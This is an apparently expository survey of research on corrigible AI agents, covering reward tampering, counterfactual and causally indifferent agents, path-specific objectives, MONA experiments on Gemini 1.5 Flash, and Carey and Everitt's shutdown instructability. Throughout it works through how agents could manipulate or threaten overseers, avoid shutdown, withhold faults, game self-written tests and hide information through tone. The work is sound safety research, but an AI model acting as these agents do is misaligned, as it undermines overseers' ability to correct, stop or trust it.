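Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse counterfactual agents alongside a simpler kind, which they call direct-learning agents. A direct-learning agent tries to maximise the reward function its user intends, and treats everything the user tells it as evidence about that function. The robot in the off-switch game works this way. A counterfactual agent maximises the reward function its user would have given it if it had followed a safe baseline policy.

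They illustrate both with a small game in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The user corrects this if the agent passes by, but the agent can also step on squares that change the reward function. A standard agent changes its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A direct-learning agent that trusts the user visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. The counterfactual agent's baseline is to go to the user and stay there. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that the baseline would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

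Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to argue that the only reason either kind of agent could have to influence feedback is to make it more informative. For a direct-learning agent, this means informative about what the user intends, and for a counterfactual agent, about what the user would have said under the baseline. In both diagrams, feedback affects the agent's reward only through the agent's own later actions, so it can help the agent only by helping it choose those actions.

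The argument depends on three assumptions:

1. Feedback changes the world only through what the agent does in response.
2. Feedback carries no information about how the world works, only about the goal.
3. The reward depends on the state of the world and not on the feedback itself.

The remaining incentive is often welcome, although it could lead an agent to interrogate people by force.

The first assumption is hard to meet in the case of shutdown, because overseers can cut an AI's power without its cooperation. Suppose the agent in the first worked example is certain that, under the baseline, its overseers would have wanted it to run. If the real overseers will cut the power with probability 0.4, or 0.1 if the agent persuades them not to, then working is again worth 6 and persuading 8.1. Using the counterfactual wish removes the agent's incentive to persuade people in order to get a different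 goal, but the agent still has an incentive to persuade people who could stop it from achieving the goal it has.

The two kinds of agent also need different knowledge. A direct-learning agent needs a prior over what people want and a model of how their feedback reflects it. The agent cannot learn this model from data inside the system, because it never observes the intended reward function, so the designers have to supply the model. They usually assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but this assumption does not hold for feedback that an agent has corrupted.

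A counterfactual agent avoids this problem because it predicts what people would say, which is at least the kind of thing it can observe. This requires the causes of their answers to be stable and learnable, and to work the same way in the real world as under the baseline.

### When the overseers object to what the AI has done

Suppose a company asks an AI to cut its energy use, and the AI switches off the ventilation in a laboratory. The overseers tell it to stop. If the AI had done nothing, the ventilation would still be on and they would have had no complaint. So when doing nothing is the baseline, the method concludes that they would have wanted the AI to carry on. It excludes alarm that the AI caused, even by behaving badly.

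The real request is still evidence about the counterfactual one, but it is weaker evidence the more likely the AI's own conduct was to alarm the overseers into making it. Suppose the AI starts with a 10% probability that its overseers would have wanted it to stop under the baseline. It expects a real request 90% of the time if they would have, and half of the time if they would not have, because its conduct alarms them. After a request, the probability that they would have wanted it to stop rises only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or about 17%. If its conduct would instead prompt a request in 90% of the cases where they would not have wanted it to stop, the probability stays at 10%.

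The method's developers acknowledge this limit. Everitt and colleagues write that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if people would not have made it under the baseline. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that the method isn't useful where people are supposed to have actual control over the agent.

The obvious fix, letting a real request stop the agent as well, means that real requests affect the agent's score again. If the agent is sure that the counterfactual wish is "carry on", it faces the same choice between 6 and 8.1 as when the overseers could cut its power.

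Designers could instead ask what the overseers would have wanted if the AI had not influenced them and they had then seen a record of what it actually did. These hypothetical overseers could object to the missing ventilation, but only if the record showed it. If the AI compiled the record, it could omit the problem. If a fixed set of cameras produced the record, the AI would have an incentive to behave well only where the cameras could see.

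Armstrong and O'Rourke propose another method, in which the agent still responds to the real event. It rewards the agent only in a small share of cases that it can neither influence nor recognise in advance. At the concert, drinks would count only for customers whose ID a human had checked. A shutdown signal could work similarly if a random device occasionally set it in place of the overseers, and the agent scored points only on those occasions. The agent would gain nothing by persuading the overseers, since their decisions would never affect its score. It would still obey them, because it couldn't tell their signals from the device's. But this only works if the agent can't tamper with the device, and the agent would follow the signal even if the overseers wanted something else.

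### Planning as though a request will change nothing

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a different way to keep the real request in force. A counterfactual planner learns a model of the world and then alters that model. It finds the best action in the altered model and performs the same action in the real world.

To build a stop button, Holtman alters the planner's model so that pressing the button has no effect in the model. The planner has no direct reason to prevent a press, because in its model the agent would keep working. In the real world, a separate rule makes the agent do nothing once somebody presses the button.

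A second design lets people enter a new reward function at a terminal while the agent runs. An agent with an accurate model of the terminal would try to control it. In Holtman's example, the agent can either make ten paperclips or enter a reward function that gives it a reward of 1 followed by 10,000 zeros. The gain is so large that the agent would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. The agent instead plans with an altered model, in which the current reward function applies forever, whatever anybody enters, so it makes paperclips. It reads the terminal again at each step, so a real update takes effect immediately.

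Overseers can stop this agent because their actual instruction counts. The agent is wrong only about what will follow from that instruction. But the people in its model still react to what it does, which can give it an indirect reason to influence the real ones. For example, it might consider threatening people unless they help it make paperclips, and its model could predict that such threats would work better if it first blocked access to the stop button. Holtman adds an interlock that stops the agent if it expects to achieve too much, but this may not catch every such plan.

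Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, had already found an indirect incentive in simulations of an earlier agent that behaves the same way. The agent runs the car factory described above, where people eventually turn against petrol cars. In the basic version, the agent never lobbied for a delay, no matter how effective lobbying was.

Holtman then allowed the people to attack the factory. In the agent's model, they ask for electric cars, but the factory keeps making petrol ones because their request has no effect. After three more steps, they conclude that something has broken and disable the petrol-car machinery. The agent therefore has an incentive to postpone this imagined attack by delaying the request that leads to it. It lobbied the real public when each round of lobbying delayed the request by 0.4 to 0.8 of a step, but not when the delay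 was 0.3 or less, or 1 or more.

At the lower strengths, lobbying gains too little to be worthwhile. At the higher ones, the agent can apparently hold off the imagined attack well enough by lobbying after the request. Holtman finds it encouraging that the incentive disappears as the agent becomes more powerful. But developers who test only a weak version and a strong one could miss the problem at intermediate strengths.

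Designers could try to deter the agent from starting fights by giving the people in its model powerful weapons. Holtman warns that this might make the agent with the terminal more dangerous. The simulations suggest this could happen because better-armed people would be a greater threat to an agent that expects to ignore their requests.

The altered model also makes the agent plan badly for real changes. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness and compares the agent to a government office that keeps granting a subsidy until the day the policy ends, even though its staff know the subsidy has failed. In one simulation, the agent interrupts production to build extra petrol-car machinery just before people tell it to switch to electric cars, and never uses the new machinery. In another, it neglects the machinery for electric cars, which breaks down soon after the switch. Holtman corrects the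 neglect by adding a penalty to the reward function, but this requires designers to foresee what later instructions will call for.

### Letting in past influence

This agent starts again from the latest instruction at every step, so it takes no account of how people came to give that instruction. Suppose an AI's monthly reports happen to reassure its overseers, and each report lowers the probability of a shutdown request by 5 percentage points. After six months, the probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1. The AI never had a direct incentive to cause this drop, but it also had no reason to avoid it, and each month it planned from the opinions the overseers held at the time.

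If the baseline for the counterfactual wish were fixed at the start, the probability would stay at 0.4. But after six months, the wish would be that of people who had never seen any of the AI's work. Designers could reset the baseline every month to keep it relevant, but they would then be accepting whatever influence the AI had already had.

Resetting could also create a new incentive. An AI that knew next month's baseline would start from next month's overseers could gain by influencing them beforehand. Everitt and colleagues show the effect of such foresight in the game with rocks and diamonds, using agents that judge the future by their current reward function. An agent that foresees that a correction will change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks, while one that plans as though its goal will never change lets the user correct it and collects diamonds.

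### Choosing the baseline

Overseers might well want to switch off an AI that does nothing, because it wastes electricity, so doing nothing may not be a neutral baseline. If the AI had never been switched on, as in the envelope example, they would have no preference about shutting it down. Plain work is a more sensible baseline, but somebody has to decide which work counts as plain, and the baseline then includes any influence that comes with that work.

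A baseline without the AI's influence also excludes the AI's help. If the AI discovers a dangerous fault in itself that nobody else would have found, the overseers in the baseline wouldn't know about the fault and wouldn't ask for a shutdown. Reporting it doesn't change what they would have wanted in the baseline, so the method gives the AI no reason to tell them. Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to report broken safety measures, which this method would need a separate mechanism to ensure.

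The same choice arises in later work on changing preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting how far and how fast an AI may move a person's preferences away from the course they would have taken under a baseline policy. They suggest that the baseline should depend on the setting, so it might be minimal intervention in some settings and what a human tutor would do in education. They note that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate if people's existing preferences involve serious harm, as in addiction or discrimination. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

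Even with a suitable baseline, the agent must predict what people would do in circumstances that its own activity prevents. Holtman faces this problem in designing an oracle, an AI that only answers questions about the future. An ordinary oracle might choose an answer that comes true because people read it. To avoid this, Holtman's oracle predicts what would happen if people saw a blank screen, but it has no records of that happening to learn from. An earlier design by Armstrong and O'Rourke gets such data by withholding some answers at random. Overseers could similarly make an AI follow its baseline for randomly chosen periods and record what they wanted at the end of each. They would lose useful work, and short periods might reveal little about what they would want after a year.

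### Idealised wishes

Older proposals change more about the imagined people than whether they have had contact with the AI. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested guiding a powerful AI by humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, described a more formal version in 2012. The AI's goal would be whatever a person would write down after reflecting for a very long time in an isolated simulated environment with enormous computing power. This is a form of indirect normativity, in which designers specify a way to find the right values rather than the values themselves.

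An AI cannot change the conclusion of such an imagined process by persuading its real overseers. Idealised people could also know what the AI had done, so they could object to the missing ventilation in the laboratory or to a fault that only the AI had noticed. In this respect, what idealised people would want is a better basis for shutdown decisions than what the overseers would have wanted if the AI had done nothing.

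But nobody can carry out the process, so the AI has to estimate its result from a model of people. When its overseers actually ask it to stop, the AI learns what they want given what they know now, but it may believe they would change their minds if they knew what it knows. It then has a reason to continue, like the robot that trusts its own guess more than its overseer's decision. If the AI's model of people is wrong, their objections can correct it only to the extent that the model treats those objections as evidence.

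## Removing the reward for influence from the agent's objective (2016–2022)

An AI that follows an imagined wish of its overseers may ignore their real request to stop. Another approach keeps the real request binding and removes only the reward for influencing it from the agent's objective. Designers first have to find the source of that reward, and causal influence diagrams help them do so.

### What a diagram can rule out

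*Agent Incentives* defines an instrumental control incentive by a thought experiment about one variable, X. Suppose the agent follows its best policy, but X responds as though it had taken some other action, d, while everything else responds to what it really did. Call the agent's utility in this case U(X_d). The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some action d gives

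E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

In the first worked example, the agent's best policy is to persuade its overseers, which has an expected value of 8.1. If it persuaded them but their wish stayed as it would have been had the agent just worked, the expected value would be only 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, so the agent has an incentive to influence their wish. An agent can have this incentive and still not try to persuade anyone. When persuasion cuts the probability of shutdown only from 0.4 to 0.35, the agent does best by working, which is worth 6. It still has the incentive, because it would get 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 if it could have the effect of persuasion without losing any reward.

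If no directed path on the diagram runs from the agent's decision through X to its utility, then either the agent can't change X or X makes no difference to its utility, so the agent has no incentive to influence X. If there is such a path, some choice of numbers for the diagram would create an incentive, but the real numbers may not. In the worked example, if shutdown scores exactly 10, an agent that simply works gets 10 whatever its overseers want, so it has no incentive to influence what they want, even though the arrows haven't changed. Ward and colleagues prove that their definition of intention has the same graphical test.

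The path has to start at the agent's own decision. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that an older definition left out this requirement. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so.

*Agent Incentives* applies the test to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. A path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. Its designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions.

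In the comments on *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), by Armstrong and Gorman, Holtman gives the example of a system that shows a user up to five posts about either cats or pandas. The user stops at the first post they don't click. They have a 50% chance of clicking each cat post and a 40% chance of clicking the first panda post, but reading that post makes them so fond of pandas that they click all the rest. Pandas average 2 clicks and cats about 0.97, so a system rewarded for real clicks shows pandas. A system that predicts clicks from the user's original opinions shows cats, because it predicts only about 0.66 clicks for pandas.

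### Planning for both answers

Designers can cut the path through the overseers' request in a similar way. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, examines an agent that plans for a world where something outside its control sets the request to "continue" and another where it sets the request to "stop". The agent maximises

q × E[N | do(continue)] + (1 − q) × E[S | do(stop)]

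N and S are the normal and shutdown utility functions from before, "do" marks an intervention, and q is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The agent still sees and acts on the real request, but it ignores its effect on which request arrives.

Taylor imitates the two interventions with a random device, much as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal. The device very rarely blocks the shutdown button and just as rarely presses it, and the agent scores points only in those cases.

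When q is 1/2 in the worked example, plain work is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Persuading the overseers and alarming them are each worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so the agent works no matter how persuasive it is.

This also solves the coin problem, in which the compensated agent built an arm to press the button on tails. When an intervention sets the request to "continue", the coin is still fair whether or not the arm exists, so the agent expects 5 points either way and has no reason to build the arm.

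The same reasoning applies when overseers stop the agent in most of the cases where its work succeeds by the agent's own standard. In the "continue" world, the causally indifferent agent values plain work at 10 and persuading the overseers to ignore the results at 9, because their reaction no longer excludes the successful cases. Unlike the compensated agent, it therefore doesn't try to persuade them.

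The causally indifferent agent also has a reason to build systems that it can stop. The compensated agent left the halting feature out of the construction machinery to save 0.01 points, despite the 1,000-point penalty after a shutdown request. With equal weights, the causally indifferent agent would save 0.005 points but lose 500 by leaving the feature out, so it includes it.

This depends on the weights. Taylor notes that setting q very close to 1 brings back a variant of utility indifference, and in this example the agent would leave the feature out if q were above about 0.99999. At more moderate weights, the agent gathers resources and delays important decisions until it sees the request, because it will then know which goal to pursue.

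### Incentives that the cut misses

One of the two problems Taylor identifies is that the agent will accept bad bets, because it plans as if the request had nothing to do with what people want. Suppose a bet counts only if the button stays unpressed. The agent wins 1 point if the overseers tried to press the button and loses 0.1 points if they didn't. In its "continue" world, they try with a probability of 0.4 and always fail, so the bet looks worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34 points. In reality the button works, so if it stays unpressed, nobody tried to press it and the agent loses 0.1 points.

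The other problem brings back the incentive to influence people. In the "continue" world, overseers may push the button, find that it doesn't work and attack the AI by other means, such as bombs in Taylor's example. If an attack leaves the agent in the worked example with a score of 2, plain work has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 in that world, while persuading people not to want a shutdown has an expected score of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. The agent will therefore manipulate its real overseers to prevent an attack that would happen only if their button failed. Holtman's car factory lobbied the public for much the same reason.

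The objective removes the agent's reward for influencing the shutdown request, but the agent can still gain by changing what its overseers want, because that affects the chance of an attack. Designers could tell people not to resist if the button fails, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic. A better repair is to have the agent plan as though the overseers' wish were the same as it would be if the agent worked without trying to persuade them. Persuading them would then be worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, less than the 6.8 for working. However, a wish is much harder to define and observe than a button press.

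The agent's normal task can also reward manipulation directly. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which a human wants a shutdown half the time, and manipulation makes them less likely to ask for one when they want it. It also earns the agent some extra normal reward, however small. Both the compensated agent and the causally indifferent one manipulate the human and then obey. The human's expected utility is −1/4, which is no better than shutting the agent down.

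Designers who hold a variable fixed must also choose its value. Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* develops Chris Olah's idea of having the agent treat the probability of a button press as fixed at the value its own policy actually produces. In one example, the agent can make 10 paperclips, destroy the button and make 9, or shut down at once. People press the button if it makes 10. The agent scores one point per paperclip if nobody presses the button, and 10 points for shutting down at once if somebody does.

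No single action is optimal here. If the agent always makes 10 paperclips, people always press the button, and the agent would do better to shut down. If it always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it would do better to make paperclips. The only stable policy is to choose between the two at random with equal probability. Both are then worth 5, while destroying the button is worth 4.5, so the agent leaves the button alone. But half of the time it shuts down although nobody asked it to.

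### Delicate states

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the method from a single request to anything designers don't want an agent to use as a means to its goal. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers may not know which beliefs to reward, or may think it wrong to reward any.

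A path-specific objective counts the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate part, Z. Designers choose a default action, ā, and score any other action, a, by

E[U | action a, with Z as it would have been under ā]

If Z is the overseers' wish and the default action is plain work, persuading them is again worth 5.4 and working is worth 6. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that earlier proposals, including counterfactual reward learning, are special cases of this idea. Cutting every path through the wish goes further than basing the agent's goal on a counterfactual wish, because it also removes the gain from persuading people who could switch off the power themselves.

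For example, suppose such an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent could push them into a river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the way. The person's position is the delicate state, and the objective holds it fixed, so the short path is scored as if the person were still blocking it even after the push. Pushing them therefore gains the agent nothing under this objective, and it takes the long path.

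Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also scored the agents with a penalty of 11 points for barging, which the agents themselves never saw:

| Agent | What it does | Points | Points after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Usually takes the long path, sometimes barges by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

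After accidentally shoving the person into the river, the third agent sees that they are there and takes the short path. Its objective gives it no reason to push people but lets it benefit once they have fallen in. An AI with this kind of objective would likewise take advantage of overseers it had accidentally reassured.

### A simulated recommender

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt then tested the method in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built in 2020. Small neural networks recommended 10 types of article to 10 types of user and earned a point for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became slightly more interested in whatever they saw. Every 10 steps, the training process replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. This favoured recommenders that made their users more predictable. The researchers ran the training 100 times,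 for 2,000 steps each time.

The experiment treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, on the view that a recommender may earn loyalty by good service. When recommenders were scored to decide which to copy, the users' actual preferences were replaced with one of three substitutes: the preferences users started with, those they would have had after random recommendations, or those predicted by a simple rule in which each user's favourite topic grows a little more popular at every step.

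All three versions slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and the version based on random recommendations did slightly better. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

Preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing people the same topics. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already hear from many sides. Overseers who get most of their information about an AI from that AI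 have less of this protection.

The method also needs a sound causal model. Beyond a single time step, designers generally cannot measure from experiments alone how much of an effect passes through one path, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. They must also divide the world into variables, observe at least part of the delicate state, and decide, on moral grounds, what counts as delicate.

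### When the agent learns the wrong cause

Armstrong and Gorman show how an agent can keep manipulating people after the reward for influence is removed from its objective. In their example, a mobile game chooses an opponent for each new player and earns money when the player buys a weapon. A longsword and a mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. Losing to an opponent with a mace makes players overrate maces, and it also teaches them how to use one.

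The designers tell the AI to predict purchases as though the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. But the AI has never seen a player who learned to use a mace and still thought the two weapons equal, so its data can't show whether players buy maces because they overrate them or because they know how to use them. If the AI settles on the second explanation, it predicts the sale even with the ranking held fixed, and it keeps choosing opponents with maces.

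Suppose an AI's reports teach its overseers how the system works and also make them trust it. If the designers hold only trust fixed, the AI may mistakenly conclude that the overseers' knowledge keeps it running, and continue to choose the most reassuring reports.

In the discussion of the post, the developers of the graphical test agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect. They had added "instrumental" to "control incentive" partly to make this clear. Armstrong replied that the danger went beyond side effects, since the agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

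### Tests on language models

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it. Their method rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. They prove that an agent trained this way has no control incentive on later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent can have one on all of them.

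In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code, and was rewarded according to how many of its own tests the code passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With *MONA*'s method, the model earned less of this reward, but its code did better on the held-back tests.

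In another task, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the application from the summary alone. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with the new method did not learn to do this. Neither task gave the model a person to persuade, so the results show only that such training can stop a model from setting up its own later reward.

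The agent's incentive shifts to influencing the overseer's judgement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note that the agent can still gain by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. The overseer also has to judge the action before anyone sees its results. When the researchers based the judgement on what a frozen copy of the model did next, the model learned to pass information about nationality to the copy.

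Two benchmarks examine related behaviour without changing how models are trained. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) gives language-model agents matched tasks in which a permitted shortcut is either helpful or useless, then compares how often they take it to measure the effect of its usefulness. In *CogManip* (2026), researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 either to be objective and respect the user's autonomy or to pursue an outcome such as making the user more dependent. High-risk manipulation fell under both instructions, but the model may have turned to more covert emotional tactics when told to pursue an outcome.

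### No reason to inform

Like an agent that follows a counterfactual wish, a causally indifferent agent has no reason to tell its overseers about a fault in itself. In the worked example, if reporting the fault lowers the agent's score for running by 1 point, staying silent is worth 5 and reporting is worth 4.5, so the agent stays silent. If reporting doesn't lower its score, the agent may do either.

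The agent has an incentive to keep its shutdown button connected, because it loses points if it misses a request to stop. This incentive covers part of Soares and colleagues' requirement that a corrigible agent repair safety measures. But Carey and Everitt note that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

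## Defining control by whether overseers ask for shutdown when they should (2023–2025)

An agent can be indifferent to whether its overseers shut it down and still leave them too poorly informed to know when they should. Carey and Everitt therefore define control by what happens to the overseers rather than by the agent's incentives. Their definition requires that the overseers ask for shutdown when they should, that the agent then stop, and that stopping not leave the overseers worse off.

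### The chatbot as a shutdown problem

In their model, the agent makes a first decision, the human makes a request (H), and the agent then decides whether to obey. H = 0 is a request to shut down. S = 0 means the agent and any subagents it has created have shut down. U is the human's utility, with 0 as the neutral level. A policy is "beneficial" if the expected value of U is at least 0.

Carey and Everitt's chatbot talks to a user who is equally likely to value the conversation and to want it over. Carrying on is worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to one who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0 to both. If the chatbot leaves users alone, they ask it to stop exactly when they want it to. If it manipulates them, their requests are reversed. The results depend on how the chatbot combines its two decisions:

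| What the chatbot does | User who values the conversation | User who wants it over | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone and obeys | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Manipulates the user and obeys | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Leaves the user alone and never stops | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manipulates the user and does the opposite of what they ask | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The chatbot in the second row obeys every request, and its users would be better off without it.

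### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A policy π is obedient if

P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

As before, "do" marks an intervention. If someone set the request to "stop" by hand, the agent would be certain to shut down. A weaker version covers only the requests that people actually make. An agent that persuaded everyone never to ask would satisfy the weaker version even if it could not shut down.

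The human is vigilant if

E^π[U | pa_H] < E^π[U_{S=0} | pa_H] ⇒ H = 0

Here pa_H is everything the human knows when deciding, and U_{S=0} is the utility they would get if the agent shut down. A vigilant human requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue is worse in expectation. They may also request unnecessary shutdowns, so someone who always says "stop" is vigilant. The agent must behave so that the human is vigilant with probability 1. The chatbot that manipulates and obeys fails this condition, because users who want the conversation over don't ask it to stop.

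An agent could meet both conditions by making itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over an electricity network, so that leaving it on costs people 4 points and switching it off costs them 10. Vigilant overseers leave it on and lose 4 points. Carey and Everitt exclude this with a third condition, caution:

E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Shutting down the electricity agent is worth −10, so the agent isn't cautious. But caution depends only on the total value, so an agent that first did 12 points' worth of good could then make its own shutdown do 10 points' worth of harm and still count as cautious.

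A policy that meets all three conditions is "shutdown instructable", which Carey and Everitt present as a variant of corrigibility. The property depends on both the agent and the particular human, so the same agent might be shutdown instructable with an attentive engineer but not with a distracted one.

### Why the conditions guarantee a benefit

Proposition 6 is that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The proof compares shutting down with continuing to operate for each state of knowledge the human might be in.

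If the human requests a shutdown, obedience means that the agent stops, so the human gets exactly what shutdown is worth. If they don't, vigilance means that continuing is at least as good as shutdown, given what they know. Either way, they do no worse in expectation than they would from a shutdown. Averaging over everything they might know gives

E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

where the last step is caution.

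The proof doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so it applies even to an agent that badly wants to stay on. It also doesn't show that the agent does much good, since an agent that always shuts down harmlessly meets all three conditions with an expected value of 0.

### Stopping at the right times without obeying

The chatbot that manipulates users and then inverts their requests gets the same average as the one that respects and obeys them. It can infer what they want from the reversed request, so it stops exactly when it should. Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the human, given what the human knows, whether or not they ask. Nearly the same proof shows that a shutdown-aligned policy is beneficial if it is also cautious.

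Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the reverse is false. The inverting chatbot is shutdown aligned but not shutdown instructable, because it fails the obedience condition. It technically meets the vigilance condition despite its manipulation, because that condition only requires a human to request shutdown when the agent would otherwise keep running and cause harm, and in those cases this chatbot stops by itself.

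Shutdown alignment doesn't require anyone to watch the agent all the time, but it does rely on the agent knowing what people want. Theorem 10 shows that if a shutdown-aligned agent remains uncertain whether the human would be better off if it stopped, it must keep the human vigilant and obey the requests they actually make, provided that it is cautious, doesn't always shut down and can reliably shut itself down. The theorem doesn't apply to the inverting chatbot, because the reversed request removes its uncertainty.

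### Whether people could change their minds

Obedience matters even when an agent knows what people want, because they could have wanted something else. In 2020 Turner proposed a test of control called non-obstruction, which an agent passes if people would be at least as well off with it running as with it shut down, even if their values were different. Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to pass.

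Carey and Everitt make the test precise with pairs of changes, one to what the human values and one to how they behave as a result. A policy is non-obstructive if, after every pair on a given list, the human's expected utility is at least what it would be under shutdown (E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]). If the chatbot's users came to care only about being obeyed, the inverting chatbot would score −1 and shutdown would score 0, so the chatbot is obstructive even though it served its users perfectly before the change.

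Theorem 14 partly confirms Dennis's suggestion. It states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if a human who was vigilant before it is still vigilant afterwards.

One direction follows from the proof above. Obedience concerns what the agent does when somebody sets the request by hand, so it still holds however the human changes, and vigilance still holds by assumption. The other direction relies on people with extreme values. If an agent disobeys once in a million uses, a person who counts disobedience as a loss of 100 million points has an expected loss of 100 points per use, which outweighs any smaller benefit. The proof constructs a person like this for every possible lapse in obedience or vigilance.

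This is why the definition requires probability 1. With ordinary stakes, people might reasonably accept an agent that fails once in a million uses, but then the theorem no longer guarantees their control. Non-obstruction also doesn't require caution. The electricity agent qualifies as non-obstructive because losing 4 points is better than losing 10. The theorem covers cases where people's values turn out to be different, but not cases where the agent itself changes those values.

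### What earlier methods must assume

The framework lets Carey and Everitt compare the earlier methods by listing what each needs in order to deliver control:

| Method | Assumption about the human | Other assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | They stay vigilant if the agent pursues its normal task as though no shutdown request will come | The agent can still obey whatever it did first; either answer is always possible; every policy is cautious | Weak shutdown instructability, which covers only requests people actually make |
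| Causal indifference | They stay vigilant if the agent plans for both answers | An obedient policy exists; the agent's best plan is cautious | Shutdown instructability |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | They never request an unnecessary shutdown | The agent learns their values exactly, knows what they have observed and controls whether it shuts down | Shutdown alignment |

The results for both indifference methods assume vigilance, the condition that manipulation would violate. Indifference removes the agent's reason to influence the shutdown request, but the agent's task can still reward manipulation, as in the earlier counterexample.

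Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the family of models that includes the off-switch game, fails when the assistant is wrong about how people respond to manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an operator who wants one of three actions, each equally likely. The assistant believes that manipulation will shift the operator's answer by one place, so it expects to make a small gain by manipulating them and still decode what they want. If it is right, the expected utility is slightly more than 2/3. If the operator answers accurately despite the manipulation, the assistant corrects for a shift that never happened, and the expected utility is −2/3. Following the operator's answer without manipulating them gives an expected utility of 2/3 in both cases.

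### Influence that the definition permits

A shutdown instructable agent may still manipulate people, as long as they end up no worse off than they would from a shutdown. Carey and Everitt mention influence on someone's mood, preferences or instructions about other matters. In their example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates a human into giving it more computing power. If the cure adds 100 points and the extra computing power subtracts 30, letting the agent continue is worth 70, so a vigilant human doesn't ask it to stop. The agent might also manipulate people into being vigilant.

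Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. This claim is too strong, at least for withholding information, because vigilance depends on what the human knows.

Suppose an agent's work has a value of 10 to its overseers in 80% of cases and −20 in the rest, and stopping it has a value of 0. Only the agent knows which case it is in. If it tells the overseers, they stop it in the bad cases, and the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it says nothing, they can only go by the average, which is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. That is better than stopping, so they are vigilant even though they never ask for a shutdown. The silent agent meets all three conditions and has avoided a shutdown in every bad case by withholding information.

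The conditions do rule out silence when the bad cases are harmful enough. If the bad cases have a value of −50, the average is −2, and vigilant overseers who understand the odds would stop a silent agent every time. To keep running, the agent would have to report the bad cases. So vigilance, unlike causal indifference, can give an agent a reason to inform people, but only when running without informing them would harm them on average.

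### A definition that needs the human's true values

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm in which the agent maximises an ordinary task reward, R, but may choose only among policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. If any such policies exist, the one it chooses is shutdown instructable by definition. Unlike the indifference methods, the algorithm doesn't assume that the agent's work will leave people's judgement intact.

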